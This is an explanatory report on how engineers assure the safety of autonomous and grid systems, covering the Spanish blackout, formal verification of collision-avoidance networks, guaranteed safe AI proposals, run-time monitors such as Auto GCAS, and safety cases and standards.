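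Other equipment followed rules that did not fit together. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The grid and a power plant could therefore both follow the rules and still leave no margin between the grid's voltage and the level above which the plant could disconnect. Engineers could have found this mistake by comparing the two rules. It is the same kind of mistake as setting delay limits for a car's camera, data network and brakes that together let the car brake too late to avoid a collision.

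The emergency defences also worked as designed. They automatically disconnected customers to deal with a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. But high voltage caused the cascade, and disconnecting customers does not reduce voltage. Equipment that could have reduced it was available, but operators had to connect it manually and ran out of time. According to Power Magazine, the investigators' simulations indicate that larger reserves of voltage control could have prevented the cascade.

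ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind, but the investigators also found that its root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. The weakness behind the blackout was therefore at least partly known, even though the exact sequence of events was new.

### Equipment outside the perimeter

Some of the generation that Spain lost came from rooftop solar panels. Data from two manufacturers of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, showed that home systems disconnected as the voltage on the main network rose. Grid operators could not monitor or control most of these systems, which were too small to matter individually but together added to the imbalance. Even if a grid company had secured every computer it owned, these systems would have behaved the same way.

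Electricity demand can cause a similar problem. A million internet-connected heaters or air conditioners that draw 2 kilowatts each use 2 gigawatts, about the output of the three large groups of Spanish plants that disconnected. If a faulty update or an intruder at the manufacturer switched them all on or off at once, demand would suddenly change by that amount, even though nobody had entered the grid company's network. Each appliance would be working normally, so a safety test of one heater would not reveal the problem.

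A sudden change of that size would not necessarily cause a blackout, because operators keep reserves for the loss of a large power station. The result would depend on the state of the grid at the time. But the company's security perimeter does not cap the risk, because the disturbance grows with the number of appliances that can act together. An AI system that scheduled charging or heating for millions of homes could have the same effect by making the same mistake everywhere.

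### Too many combinations to test

Grid operators plan for the loss of any single line, transformer or power station, and they can check each case by simulation. Checking combinations takes far longer. The Polish grid model has 2,886 links. The number of ways to lose m of them at once is

C(2,886, m) = 2,886! / (m! (2,886 − m)!).

If each simulation takes a tenth of a second, one computer can check them at this rate:

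| Links lost at once | Combinations | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,886 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 4.2 million | 5 days |
| 3 | 4.0 billion | 13 years |
| 4 | 2.9 trillion | 9,100 years |

A thousand computers could simulate every set of three failures in under five days, but would need about nine years for every set of four. These figures leave out the order and timing of the failures, the weather and the level of demand. Korkali and colleagues add that engineers have mature tools for simulating single failures, but not for the long sequences that can follow several. The review *Network resilience* (2020) likewise concludes that it is hard to prevent every infrastructure failure by listing all the scenarios in advance.

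Failures can spread when separate problems coincide. In July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic, the kind of event that operators plan for. An unexpected drop in generation in one part of the grid then led to growing overloads within minutes, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). In *SoK*, a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, Bulusu (2025) describes the same pattern more generally. Systems pass laboratory tests under normal conditions, then fail in the field when a gradual change in the equipment coincides with a timing error or an unusual operating state.

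The number of possible combinations overstates the difficulty of testing, because most sets of four lines are too far apart or too lightly loaded to affect one another, and search programs can concentrate on the dangerous ones. Engineers also do not need to list combinations of failures that have a common cause. The Spanish plants disconnected because the voltage was high, so a simulation that raised the voltage and used each plant's real protection settings could have shown many of them disconnecting together. However, the operators often lacked accurate settings, and someone would have had to think of high voltage as the threat. For systems like these, finding out what the units have in common may be more useful than testing many more combinations.

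### Full scale and restart

Some failures occur only when enough units are involved. In a test by Gunter and colleagues, eight cars were enough for a barely noticeable difference in braking to grow until a cruise control switched itself off. The coupled networks modeled by Buldyrev and colleagues collapse only after a large initial failure, and Waymo's backlog formed only because hundreds of cars were involved. Engineers can test eight cars on a road, but they cannot deliberately black out a country, so for grids they depend on simulations whose accuracy they can check only against smaller disturbances and past accidents.

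Ordinary operation also rarely tests a restart. After a total blackout, a few power stations have to start without any outside supply and build up small, separate grids, which operators then join together. In Spain, several of these attempts failed, including those in Galicia, Toledo and Andalucía, and the regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. According to Power Magazine, the attempts failed because some stations had trouble starting, voice communications failed at local grid companies and power plants, and solar and wind generation that nobody could control made the small grids unstable.

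Testing one station at a time would find some of these faults. The investigators recommend a realistic restart test every three years, along with joint exercises and at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks. But a test of one station does not include the thousands of rooftop systems that reconnect as soon as the power returns, and their reconnection can bring down a small grid that was stable. A learned controller would also have little restart data to train on, since almost all the available data would come from days when the grid was already running.

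## Can mathematical proof supply what testing lacks?

A mathematical proof can cover more cases than engineers could ever simulate, such as every combination of failures on a power grid or every position from which two aircraft might approach each other. It also covers the infinitely many cases between any two tests. Engineers call this method formal verification, and in the HACMS programme it kept attackers out of a helicopter's flight software. Proving that a machine moves safely is harder, because the proof also has to describe tyres, weather and other people. Researchers have done this for small systems, but their proofs always depend on assumptions that only observation can support.

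### What a proof consists of

A proof about a physical system needs a model, which is a set of equations for how the system changes over time. It also needs a specification of what must never happen, and a certificate, which is a function that links the model to the specification. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) compares one kind of certificate to stored energy. If the energy falls whenever the system is away from its resting point, the system must settle there.

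For safety, engineers often use a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or less in every state where the system can start.
2. B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
3. B never increases as the system moves.

A system that starts with B at zero or below can never reach a state where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe one. Showing this does not require calculating the system's path.

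Take a car braking in a straight line towards an obstacle d metres away, at a speed of v metres per second. The model assumes that the brakes slow the car by b metres per second squared, where b is at least 8. The specification is that d must never fall below zero. A suitable certificate is the car's stopping distance minus the distance it has left:

B = v²/16 − d.

The first condition holds if the car starts with enough room to stop. The second holds because v² is never negative, so B is positive whenever d is negative. For the third, the rate at which B changes is

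dB/dt = v(1 − b/8),

which is zero or negative as long as b is at least 8. If the car starts 30 metres away at 20 metres per second, B is 25 − 30, or −5. After a second of braking at exactly 8, the car is doing 12 metres per second with 14 metres left, and B is still −5.

On a wet road where b is only 5, B rises and the third condition fails. From the same starting point, the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second, even though the algebra is correct, because the model describes a different road.

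Suppose instead that the car is not already braking, and a neural network decides 20 times a second whether to brake. At speeds up to 20 metres per second, B can rise by as much as 1 metre between decisions, so the proof holds only if the network commands full braking whenever B is above −1. A program can check whether it always does if the network's inputs are d and v, but the check is much harder if the input is a camera image.

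Few systems are simple enough for anyone to write the certificate by hand. Abate describes a method in which one program trains a neural network to serve as the certificate, using a sample of states. A second program then searches all states for violations of the conditions, and any it finds are added to the training sample. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the certificate is accepted only once the search has ruled out every violation in the model.

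### Joining proofs about parts

A proof about a whole car would be unmanageable if engineers had to write it in one piece. They can divide it using assume-guarantee contracts, each of which states what a part will do and what it needs from its surroundings in order to do it. The automatic braking system might have these:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | Daylight and a clean lens | Reports any obstacle within 0.3 seconds of its coming within 40 metres |
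| Data network | At most 1,000 messages a second | Delivers each message within 0.15 seconds |
| Brakes | A dry road | Slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, starting within 0.3 seconds |

The guaranteed times add up to 0.75 seconds, the longest that a car travelling at 20 metres per second can wait before braking if it has 40 metres to stop. Engineers can replace any part with another that meets the same contract and keep the rest of the proof.

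No part of the car guarantees a dry road, so the car as a whole must assume one, which limits its operational design domain to dry roads. The Spanish grid lacked a matching pair of contracts because its rules allowed voltages high enough that some generators no longer had to stay connected.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. For example, the camera may work only if the car does not tip too far forward, while the brakes can avoid tipping it only if the camera reports obstacles early. A proof that uses such contracts is valid if each guarantee relies only on the other having held at earlier moments. Engineers can then start from a state in which both hold and extend the proof one step at a time.

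The arithmetic that joins these contracts is easy. Proving that a camera network reports every obstacle is the part nobody knows how to do.

### What the collision-avoidance networks were proved to do

ACAS Xu is a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, called the intruder, and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

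Testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters to certify earlier versions of the system. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that these simulations could not rule out faults between the tested points, and they wrote a program to prove properties of the networks instead.

Each network has 300 nodes that either pass on a number or output zero. Once each node's case is fixed, standard methods can solve the rest quickly, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property and considers a node's two cases separately only when it has to. Doing this for about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the others. In the worst case the search is still impractically slow, because even simple questions about such networks are NP-complete, which means they belong to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method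 that is always fast.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
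| The advice is consistent in a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 no answer |

The 35 refutations were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The other refutation was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also found it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that even Reluplex's proofs are not completely certain, because it used rounded arithmetic.

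Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but an aircraft receives new advice every second, and each turn it makes changes the network's next input. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice would prevent collisions.

### The same networks in flight

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the aircraft would never come within 500 feet of an intruder at the same altitude. To make the task easier, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

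The researchers worked backwards from the collisions. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this second by second. If a chain of these steps reached back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the system had allowed a collision.

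The program usually found such a chain within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network's advice was to turn back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, probably because the number representing the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees at that moment. Testers checking each piece of advice separately could easily have missed both faults.

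Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system was safe. They proved in 32 minutes that no collision was possible in the rounded system when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

The proof has gaps too. It covers networks with rounded inputs, not the original networks, though developers could close that gap by building the rounding into the aircraft. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second, and two fast aircraft approaching head-on can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in that time. They say the method could be extended to cover the moments between checks.

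They also compared their method with random simulation under the same assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches of that size would contain no collisions. An engineer who saw none could correctly conclude that collisions were rare among random encounters, but not that they were impossible.

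That may be the more useful conclusion for judging risk. Earlier evaluations measured whether ACAS Xu reduced the total number of near-collisions, but a system can do that while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened. The proof attempt found those few and their causes, but it did not measure how often real aircraft meet in those positions. Its assumptions also made some encounters harder than real ones, since a real intruder might turn away.

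### What no program can decide

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, like a car that changes from cruising to braking. Whether a hybrid system will ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question for every such system. A hybrid system can imitate any computer program, for example by storing a number in the exact level of water in a tank. A method that worked for every hybrid system would therefore also determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

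This rules out a universal method, but not proofs about particular systems, such as the three-line proof for the braking car. Engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, limit the proof to a fixed number of seconds, or accept "unknown" as an answer.

"Unknown" is common because the tools calculate with approximations. A tool starts with a box that contains every possible position and speed, then calculates a new box for one step later. It has to make the new box slightly too large to be sure of including every possible state. If each step makes the box 5% too wide, after 100 steps it is about 130 times too wide, and it will probably include an unsafe state that the real system could never reach.

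Large vision networks pose a different problem, because no formula separates images that contain a pedestrian from those that don't. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a particular image won't change the network's answer, but such a proof doesn't cover a pedestrian in a different coat. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express among the main obstacles to verifying neural networks.

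### How large a system the tools can handle

The tools work best when a network receives only a few numbers. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), there has been substantial progress with inputs such as position and speed, but camera images make the boxes loose, and tightening them takes a lot of computation.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that even the best tools cannot yet handle the networks and physical equations of real autonomous machines. Their program, CLIPPER, analyses the network and the physics together, tracks how each time step depends on earlier ones, and divides the problem further wherever its bounds are too loose. They report a significant improvement over earlier tools.

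In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the same three researchers also verify the control loop of an emergency braking system that uses a camera. They replace the camera with a small neural network that generates the image the camera would have produced, given the car's state and a few physical conditions such as lighting. The verification program can then follow the whole loop, from the car's state to the image, the braking command and the car's next state.

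An earlier tool had left 38% of the possible starting states unresolved in a black-and-white version of this problem. The new method resolved all of them, and over 80% of the starting states in a colour version that nobody had verified before. A small region of starting states counts as resolved when the program either proves it safe or finds a failure in it, so a resolved region may still be unsafe.

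The result is a real advance, but it covers only one manoeuvre. The image network also learned from simulated camera pictures, so for the proof to hold on a real road, the images it draws must match the simulator's, and the simulator's must match the world. Akinwande and colleagues accept that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the image model is accurate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

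Some researchers want to extend this approach far beyond braking. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of AI for safety-critical uses to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would rest on a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier that checks whether those effects meet the specification.

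"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 1 is a learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, which probably includes the one that generates Waymo's streets. At level 3, human experts have checked the whole model. At level 4, someone has proved that it follows from the laws of physics. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

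Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers later developed a better theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This history supports the use of theory, but it does not show what theory could have achieved alone. Bridge builders also tested materials, added safety margins and learned from collapses.

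The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has tried to put the idea into practice since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

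In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* and gave two reasons for it. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the £18 million part of the programme for training AI models and moved the money to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely to come in time to matter, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

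Its first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand attack, but notes that proof has historically scaled poorly with system size. AI could make it scale better, in which case most of the remaining risk would lie in the specifications and assumptions, which people would still have to check.

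Starting with software postpones the hardest question, which is how to describe the physical environment. A program's source code describes exactly what it does, but nobody has an equally exact description of a road.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that its proofs will only ever describe simplified and uncertain versions of the world. One example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified its onboard software, but their proof did not cover the landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions in enough detail, and expects any guarantees to last only short periods.

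Replying to Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct at 20 and at 49. The braking proof likewise needs b to be at least 8, but doesn't need the exact grip of each tyre. This answers the objection about starting conditions well, because a proof that covers a range of them does not require measuring them precisely.

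The difficulty is choosing a range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from a car's path, and the model allows people to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The pedestrian could be in the path in two-thirds of a second. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, the car can be sure of either stopping short or already being past only if

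0.5 + v/16 ≤ 2/3.

That limits it to about 2.7 metres per second, or 10 km/h, whenever it passes someone standing near the kerb. Engineers could assume that pedestrians rarely dash out, but they would then need evidence of how rarely.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible, and argued that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. The pedestrian example partly supports the first objection, at least for crowded streets. The second is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on certain conditions and the monitor checks whether they still hold.

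Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers could not easily simulate soft rubber hitting a ball, so they approximated the contact with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most human players. But a player can win while missing many shots, and Ammann notes that the approximation has no proven limit on its error. The robot's success shows that a simple model can be good enough for training, but not that it could support a safety guarantee.

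Dickson thinks supporters of the approach promise a failure rate of zero. The reply rejects this, since a proof can also establish an upper limit on the probability of failure, such as 1%. To address the worry about short periods, it proposes that operators verify a system for a limited time and then either verify it again or switch to a safe mode. This suits machines that have a safe mode, and the safe mode depends on the backup controller.

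In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects most strongly to proposals that require a model of human biology, which would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". But Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, so the critics largely agree with ARIA's new plan on that point.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair point against testing, which assumes that future conditions will resemble the tested ones. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and people may trust a system too much because it comes with a proof.

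### What observation has to supply

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how doubts about the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

At 20 steps a second, an hour of driving has 72,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 93% chance of a safe hour. To bring the risk down to one in a million per hour, engineers would have to show that the model is wrong in fewer than one step in 72 billion. At 95% confidence, that would take 3 million hours of driving with no errors in the model. Showing the same level of safety without a proof would also take 3 million hours of driving, with no accidents.

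The proof still helps, because engineers can test its assumptions separately and far more often than accidents occur. The proof in the braking example assumes that the brakes always deliver at least 8 metres per second squared. Engineers can check this by making 3,000 hard stops on a track. If every stop meets the minimum, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in 1,000 falls short under those conditions. The proof then extends the result to every combination of speed and distance in the model, which the track tests could never cover.

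Tests also find what the model leaves out. Bak and Tran's equations describe only two aircraft, so analyzing them cannot show what happens when a third appears. Once test flights or accident reports reveal such a case, engineers can add it to the model and prove the property again.

Some assumptions also stop being true after release. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, which would make earlier test results unreliable. It would also undermine any proof that assumed the old behaviour, and engineers would discover the change only by continuing to monitor traffic.

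## What do engineers and regulators rely on besides tests?

Engineers cannot yet prove that a large vision network will brake whenever it should, but they can add a simpler program that monitors the network and brakes if the network doesn't. They can also combine tests, proofs and records from the road into a written argument that the car is safe, which regulators increasingly examine alongside the test results. Engineers usually apply both methods to one car at a time, so they can miss a fallback behavior that is harmless in one car but blocks traffic across a city when a whole fleet uses it.

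### How a monitor takes over

Run-time assurance is a way of using a controller that nobody has fully verified. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its usual parts. In a car approaching an obstacle, they would work like this:

1. The AI controller proposes a command, such as continuing at 20 metres per second.
2. A monitor works out whether the car could still stop in time if it followed that command until the next check.
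3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a switch gives control to a backup controller.
4. The backup, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, brakes until the danger has passed.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent a crash, so checking that the car has not hit anything is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It has not yet crashed, but no controller can save it.

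A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks 20 times a second, the car can travel another metre before the next check. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, it travels another 6 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup once the obstacle is less than 32 metres away.

This calculation does not depend on how the neural network works, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor and backup again. That avoids part of the problem that software updates cause for road-test evidence. Hobbs and colleagues still want developers to have some confidence in the AI controller, because they see run-time assurance as an extra layer of protection.

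A sudden switch can alarm passengers or wear out machinery. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that mixes the two commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × primary command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest safety margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and β sets how sharply the system reacts as the margin shrinks. With β at 0.1 per metre, the backup contributes less than 1% of the command at a margin of 50 metres, half at 7 metres, and all of it at zero.

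### Fighter jets and a badly trained network

The best-known operational record comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, which supervises human pilots, not AI. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's manufacturer,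 Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots.

These were real emergencies, and the same monitor could in principle supervise an AI pilot. But the ground is unusually easy to avoid because it stays still and the aircraft carries a map of it. A monitor for a driverless car has a harder task because it has to detect pedestrians, who move and aren't on a map.

Singletary and colleagues tested their blending system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. The system completed all 14 tests. It kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace, but the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit. The g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The engineers had limited the commanded g-force, not the actual g-force, and the aircraft's response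 was more complicated than their model. The researchers acknowledge that the system's safety guarantees depend on that model.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centre line. The engineers deliberately trained one version only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors based on GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors checked the aircraft's position, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft when it predicted that the plane would stray too far.

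The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The Assured Autonomy project website also describes them as effective against a simulated defect in the learned component. Neither account gives a failure rate, so the demonstration supports the design but does not show how reliable it is.

### How the safeguards can fail

A backup can work perfectly and still start too late. Suppose the monitor's radar does not confirm the obstacle until it is 28 metres away. Even if the backup reacts at once, the car travels 6 metres before the brakes take effect and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Some dangers come from directions the monitor does not cover. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites tests in which existing automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

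Making a monitor more sensitive can cause false alarms. The developers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The developers therefore set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, after an alert pilot would already have reacted. Waiting is riskier for a monitor in a city, because pedestrians can change direction.

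A monitor also gives little protection if it relies on the same faulty perception as the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a car's perception system misses a pedestrian, a safety check that uses the same perception data will approve a path straight through that person. They also describe the crash in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching the pedestrian's classification between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, so it never determined where the pedestrian was going. A monitor that relied on the same tracking software would have had the same problem.

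Separate sensors reduce this risk, but some scenes may cause errors in both systems. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software also report its uncertainty, and output "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it can handle. A monitor could then slow the car before the object has been identified. This helps only if the reported uncertainty is reliable, and a network can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

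A backup may also rely on a service that fails when other systems do. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote staff answered more slowly just as hundreds of cars needed them. The taxiing aircraft was better prepared to lose a signal, because it could use conventional image processing without GPS, and its motion sensors if it had neither. But motion sensors drift, and an unnoticed acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position 18 metres off after a minute. That is enough for the aircraft to leave a taxiway, so the backup has to stop it well before then.

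### Should engineers guard the AI or make it trustworthy?

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches to these systems. In the "dependability" approach, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that they understand almost completely. In the "trustworthiness" approach, they try to justify confidence in the AI itself through better training data, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability approach but think many systems need both.

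The argument for guarding is that engineers can explain why a small braking program works, but not why a network with millions of learned weights does. Understanding how a system works also makes testing it more useful. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if conventional analysis has made engineers 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, a failure-free test can support a prediction covering about ten times the length of the test. So 10,000 hours of testing could support the first 100,000 hours of service, and experience from that service could support the next stage. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI components qualify for this approach.

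A nuclear plant without AI shows how the layers can work together. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system steps in when conditions drift towards a limit, and a highly assured third system shuts the plant down. The second system can be useful without being perfect, because each problem it solves avoids a disruptive shutdown.

The case for trustworthy AI is strongest on public roads, where a simple guard detects too little. An AI might recognise an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. More capable perception could also detect danger earlier, so the car could slow gently. Guards work much better where engineers can simplify the surroundings. For example, a shuttle on its own track does not need to recognise cyclists.

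The quality of the AI matters even with an excellent guard. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the guard catches 99% of them. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. If each of those causes a crash, the car crashes about five times as often as human drivers have reported crashes, at the US rate Kalra and Paddock used. The guard also has to make an emergency stop about every 1,000 miles, which would frustrate passengers and the drivers behind. Making the AI ten times better would reduce both the crashes and the emergency stops by a factor of ten, while a better guard would reduce only the crashes.

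The two approaches therefore support each other, and the main dispute is over how much credit to give an AI that has performed well in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a compromise in which a second AI system handles many problems early and a conventional backup handles the rest. They also propose several specialised backups, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. A detector would choose between them. They expect this to be fairly simple, but that expectation would need testing, since a detector that mistakes one setting for the other could choose the wrong backup.

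### A safety case for one car

A safety case organises such evidence into an argument. It starts with a main claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Suppose a company claims that its car can stop for any obstacle that becomes visible 40 metres ahead, on dry roads in daylight, at speeds up to 20 metres per second. A much simplified case might look like this:

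| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if braking starts within 0.75 seconds and slows it by at least 8 metres per second squared | Mathematical proof | An error in the model |
| The brakes provide that deceleration | 3,000 hard stops on a track, with none falling short | Worn tyres or an unexpected surface |
| Braking starts within 0.75 seconds of a detectable obstacle coming into view | Analysis of the longest possible delays | An overheated processor |
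| The car detects the obstacle in time | 3,000 varied encounters in simulation and on a track, with none missed | Glare, or an object unlike those tested |
| The other claims remain true in service | Records of hard stops and late detections, with limits that trigger withdrawal of the cars | Failures that the car does not record |

The whole argument is much less certain than the proof. The stopping tests and the detection tests each support a failure rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Together, they support a combined rate below two in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence. This result assumes that the proof and the timing analysis are correct, and that the test conditions resemble those on the road.

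The last row matters because a case can become outdated. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that developers have to reconsider the argument and update the cars if monitoring shows they underestimated a risk. If the problem is severe enough, a good safety culture should allow them to ground the fleet.

### When a safety case only reassures

Drawing a safety case as a diagram adds no evidence, but a hundred boxes and arrows can make the argument look thorough even if the crucial box rests on an engineer's opinion. Companies also write their own safety cases and usually want to conclude that the product is safe.

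A flawed safety case contributed to a disaster that did not involve AI. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a safety case prepared before the accident had missed the danger. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and preparing the case had become largely a paperwork exercise.

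Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to look for reasons why each claim in a safety case might be false, and want the case to rest on well-established theories. Reviewers can then use the case to find missing evidence, even though it supplies none itself. For example, the case for a robotaxi that asks for help at dark traffic lights would include a claim that remote staff answer within a certain time. Records from ordinary days might support that claim, but a reviewer who asked when it would fail could have thought of a blackout and requested a load test.

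Cofer's project tried to connect the safety case more closely to the aircraft's design. Its software linked the safety case to a model of the aircraft's monitors and backups, and another tool checked whether the guarantees of the different parts were compatible. This should help engineers notice when a design change invalidates the safety case, but it cannot show whether they overlooked a danger.

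### What the rules require

ISO 21448, one of the main standards for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot see through glare. ISO/PAS 8800, another main standard, covers risks from AI components, including their training data. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, but does not set a required number of miles or a single pass/fail test.

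These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. According to Nolte and colleagues, however, product laws typically expect developers to follow the state of the art, which can include published standards. Government rules add compulsory checks:

| Rule | Tests of the AI component | Tests of the whole vehicle or product | Audit or review | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
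| ISO 21448 | Yes, including sensors and algorithms | Yes | Review before release | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, including checks on training data | Mainly left to other standards | Safety argument for the AI | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Whatever the safety case needs | Whatever the safety case needs | Independent assessment | Yes |
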